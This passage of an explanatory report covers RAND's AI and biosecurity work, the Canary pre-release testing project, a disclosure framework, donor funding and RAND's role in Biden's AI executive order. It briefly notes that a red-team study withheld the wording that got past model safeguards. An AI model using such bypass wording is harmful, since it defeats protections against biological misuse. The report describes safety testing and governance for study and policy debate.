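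Others at RAND were less sure. The division helped hold a workshop of about 25 experts alongside that year's AI summit in Paris. According to RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, scientists and policymakers still did not fully understand how capable the leading models were in biology or how much harm they could enable.

By then some of the work had moved from measuring the danger to reducing it. In *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers had done much more to evaluate AI tools than to develop practical countermeasures, and picked seven countermeasures to develop first. In May 2026, Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues (2026) published *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*, the proceedings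 of another workshop on the subject.

Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes nine safeguards that RAND proposed in August 2026 to limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attackers. The proposal's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that AI was advancing very fast in biology but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". This is a more worried position than RAND's in January 2024, when the red-team researchers had found no measurable increase in risk, but it is not a claim that AI has already made a large-scale attack practical.

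### Canary and the problem of speed

The red-team study was too slow to repeat for every new model. It covered only two models and allowed up to 3,600 hours of the teams' time, not counting scoring. RAND published the results several months after the teams had used the models.

Canary, a joint project with the nonprofit METR, is meant to move testing to before a model's release. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary from a group of philanthropists, including about $17 million for METR. METR tests how well AI systems can act on their own, while RAND focuses on how people might misuse them. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing*, Open Philanthropy gave RAND another $10 million over three years for its part in September 2025. On RAND's *Canary* page, Matheny described the project as RAND's first to assess frontier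 systems still in development.

The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) set the goal that, by 2027, any new AI system should be able to undergo rigorous safety testing before release. RAND and METR can develop the tests, but they can't make a company hand over an unreleased model or delay releasing one that does badly. Whether the tests affect what companies release will depend on the companies, or on governments that require testing.

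### Deciding what to publish

Another problem with research on misuse is that the findings may help an attacker. Mouton and colleagues had already dealt with this on a small scale in 2024, when they published some of the models' output but removed the wording that had got past the safeguards.

The Meselson Center later developed a formal procedure, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*, and posted it in October 2025, shortly after RAND merged the center into CAST. Federal review of dangerous biological research covered only federally funded work and focused on laboratory research with certain pathogens and toxins. Much of the center's work, including donor-funded studies of AI, fell outside those limits.

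Under the framework, a project's leader answers a first set of questions before submitting the proposal. If the project is unlikely to produce hazardous information, it goes ahead with little paperwork. Otherwise, the team completes a second assessment within eight weeks of starting, and no later than halfway through the project. The team repeats both assessments at the end, when it knows what it has found.

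The team and its reviewers rate how likely misuse is and how much harm it could do, each on a five-point scale. Together the two ratings place the project in one of four groups, from no risk to critical risk. The team can publish a low-risk project freely. If the risk is higher, the team may have to leave out methods or data, and in rare cases the organisation may stop the work.

RAND staff tried the procedure on scenarios and on some of the organisation's projects. Its main weakness is that it depends on researchers, who have an interest in publishing, to recognise hazards in their own work. The framework provides for an independent review body partly for this reason. But a project leader who answers "no" to the first question skips the rest of the first form, so the reviewers could also miss a hazard that the leader overlooks.

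### A strategy for superintelligence

By September 2026 the division had widened its work on AI from particular kinds of misuse to national strategy. On 15 September RAND published *Artificial Superintelligence: U.S. Strategy for an Uncertain Future*. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields.

Jack Clark summarised the paper in issue 473 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026). By his account, RAND's researchers think too little is known about how AI will develop for the United States to settle on one course now. They recommend a strategy of "Freedom of Action", which means spending money early to keep several courses open. It aims to secure an American geopolitical advantage and to ensure that humanity survives with control over its future. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies the strategy would affect.

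The strategy has four parts:

- Invest in AI safety, in preserving human control and in sharing the benefits of AI.
- Develop ways to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, and to verify any international agreements.
- Reform national security institutions so that they can use AI and cope with its effects.
- Help citizens, companies and officials to understand AI, and prepare emergency plans.

This is close to RAND's older method of decision-making under deep uncertainty. Verification technology would be valuable if countries agreed to limit AI, and better-prepared security agencies would be valuable if they didn't. But the two aims could conflict. Secrecy to protect an American lead, for example, would make it harder for the United States to show other countries that it was keeping to an agreement.

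## Who paid for the division, and did donors shape its advice on AI?

Donors paid for all of RAND's study of model weights and part of its study of biological attacks. The largest known donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its money came mainly from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Between April 2023 and May 2025, the foundation made seven gifts to RAND, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

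| Date | Amount | Stated use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training programme; research fund on emerging technology and security |
| Probably May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity research, pandemic preparedness and training of specialists |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training programme; research fund; China center; Pardee RAND Graduate School |
| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training programme; research fund |
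| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives |
| August 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Same four uses as in October 2023 |
| **Total** | **$46 million** | |

Most of the dates come from grant listings such as *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* by Good Ventures, the couple's own foundation. The dates of the $14 million and $5 million gifts are less certain because Open Philanthropy did not give them. Naked Capitalism's *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), which summarised a Politico investigation, put a $10 million biosecurity gift in May 2023. This was probably the $14 million gift before Open Philanthropy increased it. For the $5 million gift, Good Ventures mentioned July 2024 support in *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* that matches no other gift.

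The gifts were spread over two years, and their total equals about 8% of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025 alone. The four gifts of fiscal 2024 came to $24 million, which was about 5% of that year's revenue but nearly three quarters of the $32.7 million RAND recorded in contributions, assuming it booked all four that year.

Contributions then rose to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025. Open Philanthropy's known gifts that year, including $10 million for the model-testing project Canary, account for only $12.5 million of that total. RAND did not name the other donors in its accounts, but a single donor owed about 68% of unpaid pledges, or roughly $35 million. The balance that donors had reserved for Global and Emerging Risks grew from $8.6 million to $18.6 million over the year.

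RAND thanks 19 supporters on the division's page. Apart from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, they are:

- **Foundations and charities:** Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse, the Li Lu Humanitarian Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, and the Sea Grape, Valhalla and Waking Up foundations
- **Groups that advise donors or pool their money:** the Audacious Project, Effektiv Spenden, Founders Pledge and Longview
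- **Individuals:** Chris Anderson and Jacqueline Novogratz, Jaan Tallinn, and Michael Tang
- **Others:** DALHAP Investments, Ergo Impact, Fathom and the division's own advisory board

No AI developer is on the list. The other gifts whose size is known were fairly small. Tallinn, a technology investor, gave TASP about $1 million in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation*, a tally of tax filings, lists $1 million from Founders Pledge and $250,000 from the Waking Up Foundation in 2024, though either gift could have gone to another part of RAND.

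### How a discretionary gift works

RAND's contracts normally set the research question, the timetable and the date of the final report in advance. A private grant can work the same way. In 2014 Vermont's government had to produce a report on legalising marijuana, and RAND wanted to write it. A useful study would cost at least $123,000, and the state had found $20,000. Good Ventures supplied the other $103,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Research for Vermont*. State law had already set a deadline and some of the topics, so the donors knew what work they were funding.

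With a discretionary gift, the donor chooses a person and a general field, and the recipient chooses the projects. The first $5.5 million was nearly 14 times the total unrestricted donations to RAND in fiscal 2022. With it, Matheny could start a training programme and a research fund without first persuading an agency that the subject was its responsibility. He could also recruit people before anyone had commissioned a study from them.

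The donor and Matheny probably agreed on more than the word "discretion" suggests. Open Philanthropy published the uses along with the sums, and it counted even the money for the China center and the graduate school as part of its work on AI risk. The whole $6 million gift of August 2024 went to one center. The published uses aren't entirely reliable, though. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* repeats the October 2023 list word for word, probably because somebody copied the text, and it still lists a "new" China center that was by then at least seven months old.

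None of this gave the foundation a say over RAND's findings. But training programs and research centers need money every year, so RAND had a reason to keep a repeat donor satisfied. It has the same incentive to satisfy its government sponsors, on a much larger scale, but their interests are usually easier to see. Anyone reading a study for the Air Force can guess what the Air Force wants, while few people in Congress would have known what Open Philanthropy thought about AI.

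### The proposals of June 2023 and Biden's order

On 22 June 2023, two months after the first gift, Matheny testified before the House Science Committee. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), he argued that government safety standards had helped American makers of aircraft, cars and drugs to win customers' trust, and could do the same for AI companies. A major accident, on the other hand, might cost the country its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He proposed five actions:

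- Fund ambitious research on testing AI systems before release, on designing agents that keep to a set of values in every situation, and on controls inside AI chips that would block the development of large models without safeguards.
- Offer prizes to speed up safety research.
- Make sure that American developers assess the risks before training a model, and test it before releasing it.
- Give NIST enough resources for its work on AI risk and international standards.
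- Require companies to report large computing clusters, training runs and models, and write customer checks and protection against theft into federal contracts.

For the reporting rule, Matheny suggested thresholds of more than 1,000 AI chips, 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications) or 100 billion parameters (weights). No developer was known to have used 10^26 operations on one model, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. He offered all this as his own opinion. The division probably did not exist yet, so the proposals can't count as its advice.

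President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to tell the government about their training runs, their protection of the model weights, and their safety test results. The Commerce Department was to decide which models this covered. Until it did, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same figure Matheny had used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

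The order's interim threshold for computing clusters was far higher than the one Matheny had suggested. It was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations per second, at which a cluster would need about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second in the number format common in training. A company would therefore have needed about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold, a hundred times as many as Matheny had suggested.

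The matching figure of 10^26 is consistent with RAND having influenced the order, but doesn't prove that it did. It is a round number just above the training compute of the largest models of the time, so anyone who wanted to cover only the next generation might have chosen it. The White House and RAND could also have taken it from the same conversations with companies and researchers. RAND's direct part in drafting the order, which became the subject of a Senate inquiry, is much better evidence of its influence.

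### Senator Cruz's letter

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. He argued that the order would let the government decide what Americans could see and share, discourage innovation, and protect established AI companies (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He linked it to RAND's misinformation research for the Department of Homeland Security and asked RAND to explain its role in the order within two weeks. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024), he also asked about federal contracts, meetings, and staff with government ties.

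Cruz was right that RAND had been involved. Relying on Politico's reporting, he said Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND was helping the White House draft the order. A RAND spokesperson later described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported that a senior information scientist at RAND, evidently Jeff Alstott, and others had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the reporting rules. Both descriptions could be true, because an initial recommendation can be written as draft text.

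Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023 in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). The order covered most of the same subjects but usually required less.

| Alstott's recommendation | Executive Order 14110 |
|---|---|
| Report computing clusters (for example, above 10,000 advanced chips), secure them, and check who runs very large computations on them | Reporting above a much higher threshold; identity checks for foreign cloud customers |
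| Require developers of the most powerful models to guard against theft | Developers report what protection they have |
| Require independent safety assessments, and possibly hold back unsafe models | Developers report their own test results; no power to hold back a model |
| Create a safe harbor where companies can share safety problems | No real counterpart in the rules for developers |
| Check the customers of gene synthesis companies | Screening standards, tied to federal research funding |
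| Screen synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Screening standards, tied to federal research funding |

Cruz's figure of $16 million was correct for Open Philanthropy's two AI gifts to RAND in 2023, although part of that money went to the China center and the graduate school. By the time he wrote, the foundation had given RAND $43.5 million, including gifts for biosecurity and those made in 2024.

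Cruz was wrong, however, to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. Its connection to Anthropic was through individuals. Moskovitz was a major investor in the company's first funding round in 2021, the Washington Examiner reported, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended at least four of the seven gifts to RAND, was a closer link than any Cruz cited, because he sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

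Cruz's most personal point was that Matheny was one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as people with no financial interest in the company who choose some of its directors, and eventually a majority. Matheny was one of the first trustees, but he had left in December 2023, nine months before Cruz wrote. In a notice quoted in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Anthropic said he left to prevent potential conflicts with RAND's policy work.

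Cruz was out of date, but Matheny had been a trustee when Biden signed the order, which matters more to the argument. The trust's rules prevented him from profiting from Anthropic's success, but he had a duty to help the company pursue its mission while the organisation he ran was helping to write rules for it. His reason for leaving suggests he saw this difficulty too.

### Did the money change the advice?

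RAND's general policies against conflicts of interest include training staff to avoid them, screening projects, requiring disclosure, and naming the funders of its published research. RAND described these policies in a note to both Matheny's June testimony and Alstott's, but added that testimony is not a research publication. Neither man mentioned Open Philanthropy in his written testimony, although the foundation had begun giving RAND money before either hearing. The policy of naming funders therefore did little to inform the people in Congress who were weighing the advice.

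The gifts probably did not give Matheny his concern about AI, because he voiced it before the first one came in April 2023. He warned the House intelligence committee about AI that February, and on 8 March he gave a Senate committee a statement on the subject, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023). But the same foundation had already provided almost all the money for the Georgetown center he founded, some $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner.

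The newspaper also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them, which some see as giving wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. That seems the best account of what happened at RAND. Open Philanthropy said it made its first gift because Matheny's past work had impressed it. A foundation that picks its recipient this carefully doesn't need to dictate conclusions. Its money pays for more researchers, fellows and studies, and people with other views may have nobody available when the White House wants advice on a draft.

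One result counts against the idea that donors bought RAND's conclusions. In September 2023 Alstott told senators that existing models could already help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Four months later, RAND published its partly donor-funded experiment, which found no significant benefit from using a model to plan an attack. The two statements are compatible, since a model could help someone without helping more than the internet does. Still, a donor hoping for evidence in favour of new rules would have preferred a different result. But a single study can't show much about how RAND chose its questions, which is where discretionary money has the most influence.

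Cruz's charge that the rules protected large companies is harder to judge. Matheny had told the House committee that many AI companies wanted oversight because it was "good for business". Yet the reporting rule would have applied first to the largest developers and exempted most smaller ones. Alstott's proposal to hold back models until they passed a safety review might well have favoured companies that could afford to wait, but the White House did not adopt it.

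### After the order

President Trump revoked Biden's order after taking office in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, kept investigating groups that had supported it. He questioned the Future of Privacy Forum about its support for the "now-rescinded" order (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*).

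In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on government documents showing that Matheny, while at the White House, had hired Ben Buchanan from the Georgetown center to work on AI policy. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. According to Axios' *Scoop*, Cruz had asked four agencies about this kind of hiring in 2024 because outside organisations can pay the salaries. Georgetown paid Buchanan, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so donors did not end up paying for his White House work. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. The hiring took place before Matheny joined RAND, so it is relevant to his ties to the foundation rather than to the division.

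Biden's interim rule identified models by the computing power used to train them. Under Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency instead decides which models count as "covered frontier models" by testing their cyber abilities, according to the text in the Federal Register. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the tests are classified. Developers choose whether to submit their models.
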